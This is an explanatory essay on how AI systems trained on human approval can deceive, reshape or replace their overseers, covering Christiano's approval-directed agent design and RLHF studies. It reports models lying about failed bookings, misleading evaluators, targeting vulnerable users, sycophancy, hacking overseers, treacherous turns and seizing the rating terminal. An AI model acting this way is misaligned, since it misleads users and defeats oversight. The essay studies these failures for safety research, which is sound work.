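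Feedback tampering interferes with the feedback that trains the reward function, and is roughly what the researcher Abram Demski calls the "hard problem of wireheading". It is manipulation when the agent gets the user to give feedback that raises its reward without helping the user. But Everitt and Hutter also count it as feedback tampering when an agent prevents the user from giving feedback while it exploits a faulty reward function. In that case the agent has taken control of the rating channel without changing the user's judgement.

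Input tampering changes the information the reward is based on. For example, an agent might glue a picture in front of its camera to make the task look finished. This tampers with the rating machinery if a program scores the camera feed, but it deceives Hugh if he watches the feed and rates what he sees.

Other researchers use these words differently. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, uses "wireheading" for rewriting the source code of the reward function. *REALab* (2020) uses "tampering" for corrupting human supervisors as well as reward functions. A claim that a method prevents tampering may therefore apply to Hugh's database but not to the misleading summary.

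### Incentive, intent and harm

Carroll and colleagues use four criteria to characterize manipulation by AI systems: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The simpler definition used so far requires only that the agent deceive, reshape or replace the overseer in a way that raises actual approval but not considered approval.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives by diagramming what affects what. If a path runs from the agent's actions through the overseer's beliefs to the reward, the agent has an incentive to change those beliefs, but it may never learn to act on it. A language model can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating novels, without any reward for manipulating people. The simple definition counts this behaviour as manipulation if it misleads an overseer into giving a higher rating.

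Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They point out that a definition without this criterion may count accidents as manipulation, such as when an agent misleads someone once while trying actions at random. The simple definition has this drawback. However, intent is hard to measure because many proposed tests need access to the system's values and its picture of the world, which are difficult to find inside a language model.

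Laws also differ on whether manipulation requires intent. Market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could infer an AI system's intent from its designers, its users or the purpose of the product, or could ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. Knowing the intent helps an overseer predict whether the behaviour will happen again. It matters less in deciding whether to trust a rating, since an accidental deception distorts the rating as much as a planned one.

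The simple definition also doesn't require harm. Suppose Hugh is prejudiced against a good plan and rates it 0.3, although he would rate it 0.8 if he thought it through. Arthur lies about who proposed it, and Hugh's rating rises to 0.8. Hugh is better off and the gap between his actual and considered ratings has closed, but Arthur still manipulated him. Carroll and colleagues discuss similar cases, such as changing the default choice on organ donor forms to increase registrations. Some people consider this beneficial manipulation, while others think bypassing someone's deliberation is itself a harm.

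Measuring harm requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. People's preferences change even without an AI system, and people disagree about which changes are bad. The simple definition doesn't solve this problem because it is partly circular, defining manipulation by considered approval and considered approval as the rating of someone who has not been manipulated. Listing the kinds of manipulation makes the definition less circular, since an observer can often identify a false belief or a new overseer without a theory of manipulation. It is harder to tell whether a change in values is manipulation, because a good education also changes people's values.

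### Hard cases

Carroll and colleagues give an example of manipulation by telling the truth. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real, recent plane crashes. Arthur could do the same by telling Hugh every advantage of a rival plan except the one that matters, its low cost. This counts as deception if it gives Hugh a false picture and leads him to give a higher rating than he would if he knew the rest. Omission alone doesn't count as deception, because every useful summary leaves things out.

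A good argument can raise actual approval without raising considered approval when considered approval is already high. If Hugh rates a change of supplier 0.4 and Arthur shows him that the present supplier is nearly bankrupt, his rating may rise to the 0.8 he would have given with full information. Arthur has not manipulated Hugh, because it informed him without deceiving, reshaping or replacing him. If an argument also changes Hugh's values, the best test is probably whether the earlier Hugh would endorse the change after hearing the objections and having time to think.

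Hugh may recognize flattery and still be influenced by it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, at least to some degree. They consider influence that people know about to be persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, doubt that manipulation is so closely tied to covertness, because guilt trips and other emotional manipulation can work in the open. Flattery can too. If Hugh discounts it and his rating doesn't change, the attempt has failed. But if he sees through it and still adds 0.1 because it put him in a good mood, Arthur has manipulated him by briefly changing what he is inclined to approve. Calling this coercion would be odd, since Carroll and colleagues elsewhere describe coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable option.

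People can also ask to be influenced. A user might want a recommender system to make them more interested in mathematics. If they are well informed and approve of this change beforehand, their considered approval rises too. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and perhaps asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The later question is weak evidence by itself, because someone who had been turned into a yes-man would approve of the change. It is safer to rely on consent the person gave before the influence began, with a fair idea of what it would do.

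Advice about a successor is harder to judge. Suppose Arthur recommends that Hugh make Ruth the overseer. She is an engineer who understands the work better than Hugh does and is likely to give Arthur higher ratings. If Hugh would still choose her knowing all this, Arthur has not manipulated him, even if its ratings rise. If Arthur searched for a lenient overseer and then told Hugh only about her qualifications, it has deceived him to get him replaced. Hugh may struggle to tell these cases apart, because the gaps in his knowledge that make a wiser successor desirable also make one hard to recognize.

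## Whether choosing the most approved action rewards manipulation

In 2014, a commenter challenged Christiano's claim that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgements. Christiano's post on Arbital had contrasted Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. The commenter thought Arthur looked a lot like an AIXI with a time horizon of one step, which maximizes only the next reward. The commenter suggested that if Arthur discovered a flaw in human psychology that would make whoever enters the next rating give it full marks, Arthur would use it.

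The objection has four premises:

1. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating.
2. At least one action open to Arthur would change how Hugh rates things, or who does the rating.
3. Arthur can foresee this change.
4. When Arthur compares actions, the changed rating counts in favour of the action that caused it.

If all four are true, and the changed rating is higher than any rating Arthur can get honestly, Arthur will manipulate Hugh. Most of the 2014 exchange was about whether the changed rating counts.

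### Choosing an action and changing the standard

Christiano replied that Arthur's decision affects its rating in two ways. Arthur's choice of action determines which of Hugh's ratings applies, and the action can also change the ratings themselves. A one-step AIXI takes both effects into account, but Arthur considers only the first.

Arthur can do this because it predicts a rating for every available action and compares the predictions. If it expects Hugh to be in a generous mood when he enters his ratings, all the predictions go up together. Christiano stressed that Hugh must therefore also rate actions Arthur didn't choose. If Hugh rated only the chosen ones, he would rate flattering remarks only when he had just been flattered. Arthur would learn to expect inflated ratings for flattery and ordinary ratings for everything else, so it would behave like the one-step AIXI.

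In Christiano's example, action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Suppose he would normally rate X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6. After X, he would rate them at 0.7 and 0.8. A one-step reward maximizer does X because it expects a rating of 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y. Arthur compares how Hugh would rate both actions in the same mood, either 0.5 with 0.6 or 0.7 with 0.8. Y is rated 0.1 higher in both moods, so Arthur does Y whatever it believes about Hugh's mood.

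This is a good answer to one kind of manipulation. Arthur has no reason to put Hugh in a good mood or lower his standards for every action, because that doesn't change which action Hugh rates highest. But the answer works only when the manipulation raises both ratings equally, as X does, and an action could instead make Hugh prefer that action over the others.

### When the hacked overseer prefers the hack

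The commenter's next example was an argument that would "mindhack" Hugh if he read it, giving him an alien set of values and making him approve of Arthur. Christiano simplified this to a choice between two actions, NULL (do nothing) and HACK, each of which Hugh could rate before or after being hacked. He gave no numbers, but the four ratings might be:

| | NULL | HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.8 | 0.1 |
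| Hugh after the hack | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A one-step reward maximizer picks the action that would get it the higher rating. It hacks Hugh, because the hacked Hugh would give it 1.0, while the present Hugh would give it 0.8 for doing nothing.

Arthur wants to know how Hugh will rate both actions, which depends on whether Hugh will have been hacked by then. If p is the probability that Arthur gives to its own hacking, it expects these ratings:

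NULL: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p

HACK: 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.1 + 0.9p

The two are equal when p is about 0.47. If Arthur thinks there is a 10% chance that it will hack, it expects 0.74 for NULL and 0.19 for HACK, so it does nothing. At 60%, it expects 0.44 for NULL and 0.64 for HACK, so it hacks.

In his comment, Christiano weights the unhacked Hugh's ratings by the probability of hacking and the hacked Hugh's ratings by the probability of not hacking. With those weights, Arthur would hack only if it thought hacking fairly unlikely. But Christiano concludes that Arthur hacks if the probability of hacking is high enough, which fits the formulas above, so he probably swapped the weights by accident.

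Arthur's belief about whether it will hack Hugh is self-fulfilling. If Arthur is sure it won't, it expects the present Hugh to do the rating, so it does nothing. If it is sure it will, it expects the hacked Hugh to do the rating, so it hacks. The rule "take the highest-rated action" doesn't favour either belief. Christiano admitted that it was hard to know what would happen, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to break the tie.

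Christiano still saw an important difference: a one-step AIXI hacks whenever that is the only way to get the maximum rating, while Arthur has no built-in incentive to hack and can only create one by expecting to hack. His reply therefore only partly removes the fourth premise, because the changed rating still counts in proportion to how likely Arthur thinks the change is.

### How much protection this gives

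Arthur hacks when p is above d/(d + h), where d is how much more the present Hugh likes NULL than HACK, and h is how much more the hacked Hugh likes HACK than NULL. In the example, this threshold is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.8), or about 0.47.

Suppose the hack would turn Hugh into a yes-man who gives every action a 1. Then h is zero, and Arthur prefers NULL unless it is completely certain that it will hack, in which case the actions tie. A one-step reward maximizer would hack to get 1 instead of 0.8. Arthur would prefer to hack only if the hacked Hugh rated hacking above the alternatives.

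The protection is weaker if Hugh doesn't recognize the hack. If he mistakes HACK for a slightly odd software update and rates it only 0.1 below NULL, d is 0.1. With h still at 0.8, Arthur hacks once it thinks the chance of hacking is above 11%.

Allowing ratings far below zero, which helped with the collapsing bridge, can make this worse. Suppose the hacked Hugh rates NULL at −100 and HACK at 1, while the present Hugh still rates them 0.8 and 0.1. The tipping point falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 101), or less than 1%. If the present Hugh instead rates HACK at −100, the tipping point returns to about 50%. Hugh therefore has to recognize the hack and rate it very badly, because the hacked Hugh may rate leaving him alone just as badly.

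If Arthur has run for a year without hacking anyone, it has good evidence that p is low, which gives it a reason to keep behaving that way. However, Christiano's scheme allows Hugh to rate an action long after Arthur took it. Christiano called this a particularly troubling case because a future Arthur might escape, take over the ratings and give the highest rating to whatever actions had helped it escape. If the present Arthur expects this, it has a reason to take those actions.

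Even a small daily risk can then matter. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance each day that someone will take over the ratings and rewrite the old ones. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 days is about 63%, well above the tipping point in the example. If the system refused any rating entered more than a day late, Arthur would have to consider only the first day's 1%.

Christiano regarded this as a much subtler problem than the usual ones with AIXI and thought there were many ways to avoid it. To defend against this kind of attack, he relied more on limiting what Arthur could do in a single action and on changing the definition of approval than on Arthur's indifference to changing the standard.

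### Asking Hugh instead of acting

In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, a short follow-up, Christiano defined an action's rating as what Hugh would say if Arthur asked him to rate the action instead of taking it. Arthur has not hacked Hugh in that hypothetical, so it compares ratings of 0.8 for NULL and 0.1 for HACK and does nothing. The probability p no longer matters because Hugh's rating after being hacked doesn't count.

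Engineers can collect data that match the definition. Hugh rates some of the actions Arthur proposes, and engineers use his ratings to train a model of his judgement. While he decides, Hugh can consult another copy of Arthur, which he oversees in the same way with help from yet another copy. In principle, this lets him judge proposals he wouldn't understand alone. At first Arthur has little training data and isn't much help. As it improves, so do Hugh's ratings, which improve Arthur further.

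The difficulty is making Arthur learn this definition instead of a similar one. The commenter in the 2014 exchange suggested that Arthur might learn that approval is 1 for any action that takes over the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings. If nobody has ever taken over the terminal, "what Hugh would say if asked" and "the number that ends up in the database" fit the past ratings equally well. They differ only for actions such as HACK, where a mistake would be harmful. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty about smiling faces.

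Christiano's post expects a clever Arthur to learn where the ratings come from, which leaves open that a capable agent could foresee how its actions would change them. But he suggested that even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. If so, an agent may learn that Hugh dislikes hacks before it is able to carry one out. That is some comfort during development, but we still don't know which of the two definitions a more capable Arthur will use when they conflict. Christiano mentioned "approval-directed learning" as a way to keep a system from picking up complicated concepts nobody wanted, but he didn't explain how it would work.

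### Someone else at the terminal

Christiano explained why Arthur had no incentive of its own to take over, then wrote that the main vulnerability was now outsiders. Someone who displaced Hugh could approve of manipulating him, and especially of whatever had helped them displace him.

Suppose an intruder called Victor wants the password to the ratings terminal. Hugh would rate keeping it secret 0.9 and sharing it 0. Victor plans to change these ratings to 0 and 1. If Arthur thinks there is a 50% chance that Victor will get in, it expects a rating of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for keeping the password secret and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for sharing it, so it gives Victor the password.

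This is harder to prevent than HACK, because Arthur can learn little about Victor's chances from its own good record. Victor could get Arthur's help just by seeming likely to succeed. In what Christiano called the most pathological case, an outsider gets the chance to enter false ratings only because Arthur expected them and changed its behaviour.

A definition that refers to Hugh by name would exclude Victor's ratings, but a system that learns from whatever appears in a database has no direct way to tell who typed each number. As an ordinary security measure, Hugh could sign his ratings with a cryptographic key that Arthur can't reach, and the system could ignore unsigned entries. This would keep Victor's ratings out unless he got the key or talked Hugh into signing for him.

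Hugh might also approve of Arthur influencing his judgement, for instance by making him less impatient with long reports. Christiano pointed out that Arthur would then have a reason to do it.

### A wrongly specified overseer

An agent can also deceive Hugh without changing anyone's ratings if it has been predicting the wrong person's ratings from the start. The premises about changing ratings don't matter here, so Christiano's distinction between choosing an action and changing the standard doesn't help.

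Suppose the designers try to describe Hugh to Arthur but accidentally describe Otto, who wants to run Hugh's company himself. Arthur takes whatever action it thinks Otto would rate highest. If Otto approved of emptying the company's bank account on the first day, Hugh would notice and fix the program, and Otto would lose his influence. Otto would therefore approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh until Hugh could no longer intervene. AI researchers call it a treacherous turn when a system behaves well while people can correct it and stops once they can't.

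Otto doesn't have to exist or know anything about Arthur. Arthur only has to predict what someone with Otto's aims would say after considering the situation.

Christiano replied that a failed description of Hugh is unlikely to pick out another mind as capable as Hugh's. This seems right for a description in plain language, because a system that understands English is unlikely to take "the head of our accounts department, after a few hours at his desk" to mean an ambitious rival. Christiano was less confident about agents that learn from examples. Besides false ratings from outsiders, he listed two ways these agents could end up with an overseer like Otto.

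Arthur could come to believe it is in a simulation run by somebody who wants to influence it, and would then try to predict that person's ratings. In his later post on Arbital, Christiano explains why this could be hard to rule out. If someone makes 999 simulated copies of Arthur that see exactly what the real one sees, and Arthur considers itself equally likely to be any of the thousand, it gives the real Hugh a weight of one in a thousand. Christiano notes that many people might want to influence a powerful system's predictions if they could do it with few resources.

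The other problem is that the simplest explanation for Hugh's ratings might be a program that copies them to gain influence over Arthur. Learning systems usually favour simple explanations that fit the data. A short program that pursues its own goal, and infers that it should imitate Hugh for now, might be simpler than an accurate model of his mind. Its predictions would match Hugh's ratings until diverging served its goal.

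*Possibility of act-based agents*, a wiki page by IssaRice that collects doubts about the design, describes a similar worry. Hugh pursues goals, so a system that predicts him in detail may have to contain something that does too. Such goal-directed processes inside Arthur might eventually overpower its approval-directed behaviour.

These cases are speculative, and Christiano considered most of them obscure. They depend on a predictor powerful enough to contain a capable planner, or on Arthur taking arguments about simulations seriously. But if one occurred, Christiano's usual remedy of having Arthur consult the real Hugh would be unreliable. Arthur consults Hugh only when it predicts a high rating for that, so if it is predicting Otto's ratings instead of Hugh's, it will consult Hugh only when it expects Otto to approve.

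### Proposals that persuade the person who reads them

Asking Hugh for approval before acting protects him from manipulation that works only if Arthur carries it out. If Arthur proposes to drug Hugh's coffee, Hugh considers the proposal while he is still sober and rejects it. But Hugh still has to read the proposal, and the text itself can influence him.

In a later post on Arbital, Christiano conceded that an approval-directed system has an incentive to manipulate ratings, but argued that it has this incentive only through the actions it shows to a person, not through their effects when carried out. This removes many opportunities for manipulation, but the system will still favour proposals that distort the judgement of anyone who reads them.

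The commenter's mindhacking argument is an example of this. Suppose HACK means "send Hugh this argument", and Hugh has to read the argument to decide whether Arthur should send it. The argument changes Hugh's values before he gives a rating, so he rates HACK 1.0 instead of 0.1. That is higher than the 0.8 for NULL, so Arthur sends the argument, as the one-step reward maximizer would.

The 0.1 in the table depends on Hugh being able to judge the action without reading the argument, perhaps from a summary such as "Send Hugh an essay that will replace his values." Such a summary has to be honest, but if Arthur writes it and chooses the wording that Hugh will rate highest, it will probably omit that the essay will replace Hugh's values.

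Another commenter imagined an unlimited computer and an atom-by-atom scan of Hugh. The computer gives a simulated copy of Hugh a detailed description of each action Arthur might take and a dial to show his approval. Arthur then takes the action with the highest score. If the computer tries long sequences of actions, it will eventually find one whose description brainwashes the copy. Someone replied that the harm happens when the copy reads the description, not when Arthur carries out the sequence. That is true, so the real Hugh may be unharmed. But Arthur would still be acting on a plan that nobody had judged sensibly, because it chose the plan for its description's effect on the copy.

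Christiano hoped to make Hugh much smarter than the process that proposes actions, by giving him help such as the extra copies of Arthur. This should make most misleading proposals easier to spot, but even an unintelligent process will find one that fools him if it tries enough. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 would badly mislead Hugh. If Arthur shows him ten, the chance that at least one misleads him is about 0.1%. If Arthur instead tests 10,000 on an accurate model of Hugh, the chance that at least one would mislead him is about 63%, and that proposal may well get the highest rating.

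Using AI systems to check the proposals raises the same question about the checkers. One commenter objected that each level of checking could protect the level above from hypnosis or brainwashing but would have the same problem itself. Christiano replied that this causes trouble only if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed one. In his design, the lowest levels follow simple rules without planning. Simple rules can still favour manipulative text. A rule such as "reuse phrases from reports that Hugh rated highly" doesn't involve a plan to mislead him, but if he tends to overrate confident reports, it will make later reports more confident.

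### How much fits into one action

Christiano's other main defence was to limit what Arthur could do in one action. If every action is too small to contain a plan for taking control, and there are only a few to choose from, Arthur is unlikely to find one that changes the rating process. This denies the second premise, that such an action is available.

The commenter who had compared Arthur to AIXI pointed out that a step could last longer than it appeared to, and Christiano then suggested small actions. Suppose Arthur launches a network attack that immediately cuts its connection to the ratings terminal. The attack program then takes as long as it needs to gain control of the terminal, reconnects it and enters a perfect rating. If Arthur measures a step from one rating to the next, the whole takeover fits into one step. The designers may have meant a step to last a second, but Arthur could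 learn a different meaning from the data.

A different commenter thought Christiano was relying on an intuitive distinction between actions and outcomes, and argued that people approve of actions because of what they are for. If Arthur asks permission to move its foot, Hugh can think about the request for hours without learning anything useful. The movement might be pointless, or it might be the first step towards the cupboard where Arthur keeps a deadly virus. On this view, the design still has to deal with everything people value and only moves the problem elsewhere.

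Christiano agreed that Hugh must reason about his goals and that Arthur must predict the results of that reasoning. He had meant to move the problem into Arthur's predictions, where he thought mistakes would be less dangerous. He also thought designers could apply approval at every scale, treating each bit a program sends to a motor as an action and also asking for approval of the larger movements those bits produce.

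But the size of the action changes what Hugh can catch. He can't sensibly rate a single bit, but an action large enough for him to understand may also be large enough to hide a plan. IssaRice observes that Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action. Hugh can judge that instruction easily, but Arthur could carry it out in many ways, some of which Hugh would hate.

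If Arthur takes small actions, Hugh must approve every step of a sequence that ends in manipulation, which is a real obstacle. If Hugh had an independent 20% chance of catching each bad step, a ten-step plan would get past him only about 11% of the time. If Arthur compares only single actions, it is also unlikely to stumble on the right ten steps in order. The obstacle is much smaller if something is planning the sequence, because a good planner would choose steps that each look harmless. Hugh can also approve a larger plan and watch Arthur carry it out. Christiano considered this an easier form of the problem because Hugh can still step in.

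### Whether Arthur is maximizing approval at all

Christiano's post described a program, Arthur, that considers every action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. A reader asked whether the point wasn't to avoid goal-directed behaviour. Arthur still seems to have the goal of getting a high rating.

Part of the answer is that Arthur doesn't try to bring high ratings about. It consults its predictions much as a driver consults a map, and a driver who takes the shortest route isn't trying to make the map show shorter routes. Another reader argued further that Arthur's policy differs from one that designers selected for maximizing a reward signal. If the predictor is a little wrong, Arthur will probably perform a little worse rather than work against people. This is plausible for small, random errors, but it doesn't answer Carey's point about an agent that searches a huge number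 of actions.

Christiano goes further and rejects the first premise with his idea of approving the agent's internal steps. An internally approval-directed Arthur wouldn't look for proposals that fool Hugh, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. According to a comment that IssaRice quotes, it isn't clear how much this achieves. Maximizing approval means taking the action with the highest score. If Hugh disapproves of choosing that way, Arthur needs another procedure, which may turn out to be much the same unless somebody specifies it mathematically.

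Approval could also become circular. Another commenter suggested that an AI system might convince Hugh that its actions are fine because he would approve of how it chose them, and that its way of choosing is fine because he would approve of the actions. If Hugh accepts both arguments, he may never examine the actions or the method on their own merits.

In the 2014 exchange, Christiano worried most about whether many small approved steps would add up to behavior Hugh approved of overall. He thought such an agent might be more fragile than a goal-directed agent built from goal-directed parts. In a goal-directed agent, one part can correct another's mistake because both serve the same goal. If each part of Arthur does only what Hugh would approve of at that point, nothing guarantees that any part will detect when the combined result is a report that misleads Hugh.

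## What systems trained on human ratings have done

Chatbots trained on human ratings provide the best available evidence of what happens when people's ratings shape a machine's behaviour, although they are not approval-directed agents in the sense Christiano meant in 2014. There is good evidence that this training can produce models that deceive their raters, but weaker evidence that it produces models that reshape or replace them.

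A model can mislead raters without planning to. Training makes it repeat whatever earned high ratings, so if raters overrate confident answers, it becomes more confident. A model that planned to influence its raters would predict their reactions and choose its words to produce particular ones. It would try something else with a rater who dislikes confidence, whereas a model that had only picked up a confident tone would keep using it.

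### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

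They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. The readers had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

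The evaluators' verdicts were their actual approval, and the correctness of an answer can stand in for considered approval here. Careful readers with no time limit had settled the answers to the questions, and a program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests.

Training replaced those verdicts with rewards that were easier to obtain. For the questions, the reward was a score from a reward model. One version of this model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

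| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's output. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after RLHF, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

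Before RLHF, the question-answering model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. In one example, it began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read after RLHF, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's pre-RLHF program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

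This is deception in the sense used here, because the evaluators came to believe false things and gave higher ratings as a result. The models need not have planned it, since they never interacted with the evaluators, and training would have reinforced any style of argument or code that earned the reward. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on the RLHF models, although a similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Perhaps the RLHF models had no internal sign of intent, or perhaps the detector was measuring the wrong sign.

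When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often. The problem therefore seems to come mainly from the gap between hurried and careful judgments, and less from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers didn't test how the results would change with more or less capable evaluators.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern when they optimized language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation nearly tripled. The models did this despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. Competition for approval was enough to select for deception, so these results don't show that the models planned it either. It is uncertain whether real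 audiences would reward the same tactics to the same degree.

### Learning which users to manipulate

A model that can tell its raters apart can get better ratings than it would by using a single misleading style on all of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the tests, but within a few rounds of training it had learned harmful ways to get better feedback.

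In one test, users asked a chatbot to book tickets, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Another test is closer to reshaping. The researchers simulated users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and many more users went ahead. It therefore gained from changing users in a way that raised their later ratings, as in the fourth premise of the objection to Arthur. The researchers accept that this set-up was unrealistic.

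Researchers also tested what happens when most users give sensible feedback. In conversations that resembled therapy, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging behaviour such as drug use or violence. These users' profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage such behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

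If the chatbot gives harmful advice only to the 2% of users who are vulnerable, the behaviour is hard to find. An inspector who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will see about two examples. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, presumably because few of their prompts resembled those users.

The researchers tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of it, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to catch this kind of manipulation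 than a false statement.

Williams and colleagues looked for a plan by giving the trained chatbot a private space to write its reasoning before it answered. With vulnerable users, it often wrote about steering or deceiving them, nearly always with the justification that this was for their own good. In rare cases it wrote down a plainly harmful motive.

This is suggestive, but language models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reach their answers. The chatbot hadn't used such reasoning during training, and it sometimes misread a user's situation in a way that justified the behaviour training had rewarded, which the researchers call "RL-induced motivated reasoning". A habit of flattering everyone wouldn't distinguish vulnerable users from others, but a simple learned rule, such as encouraging anyone who seems dependent, could produce the same behaviour.

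Paid raters are harder to target than users, who reveal much more about themselves in conversation. The model usually has no information about the individual rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, thumbs-up data contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, a very widely used chatbot. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

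OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked useful on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together, rather than the ratings alone, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

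Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated test results looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company chose the favourable user data over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. Users' preference for flattery could therefore affect both a model's training and the decision to release it.

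Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had learned how to influence its raters. If people sometimes reward agreement and training gives their ratings more weight, the model will agree more. The account also doesn't measure changes in users' beliefs or values, so it is better evidence that ratings favour flattery than that flattery changes what users believe or value.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This might help prevent advice that pleases people today but causes trouble next week. But a longer horizon also rewards gradually changing the users themselves, such as by making them impatient with caveats.

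### What flattery does to the people who rate it

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how people rate a flattering assistant and how it affects them. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that each writer was at fault, but eleven leading models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

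The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the readers who had faulted them. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at about two points for how right people felt and one and a half points for their willingness to make repairs. Yet in both experiments people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted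 the assistant more, and were more willing to use it again.

The result is consistent with both deceiving and reshaping. If a participant really was at fault, the chatbot gave them a false belief. They may have become less willing to apologize because of that belief, or because what they care about changed. Participants answered soon after the conversation, so we don't know how long the change lasted. They might also have rated the responses highly just because they enjoyed being agreed with, before any change in their views could affect the rating. Cheng and colleagues made the chatbot sycophantic themselves, so the experiment shows what training for high ratings would lead to, rather than what a model planned.

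There is similar evidence from a much larger study of real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead users to hand over their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but that can still involve many people when a chatbot has millions of users.

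The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users often asked for the answers they got, such as whether a partner was manipulative or what message to send, and they rarely challenged them.

When there were signs of actual harm, ratings were still above average if users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted on the chatbot's words or moral judgements in a way that went against their values. The users who had acted often expressed regret. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had written or coached, and many quickly wished they hadn't. This is close to the difference between actual and considered approval, because users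 marked the chatbot down once they saw the problem, while those who still believed something false had no reason to.

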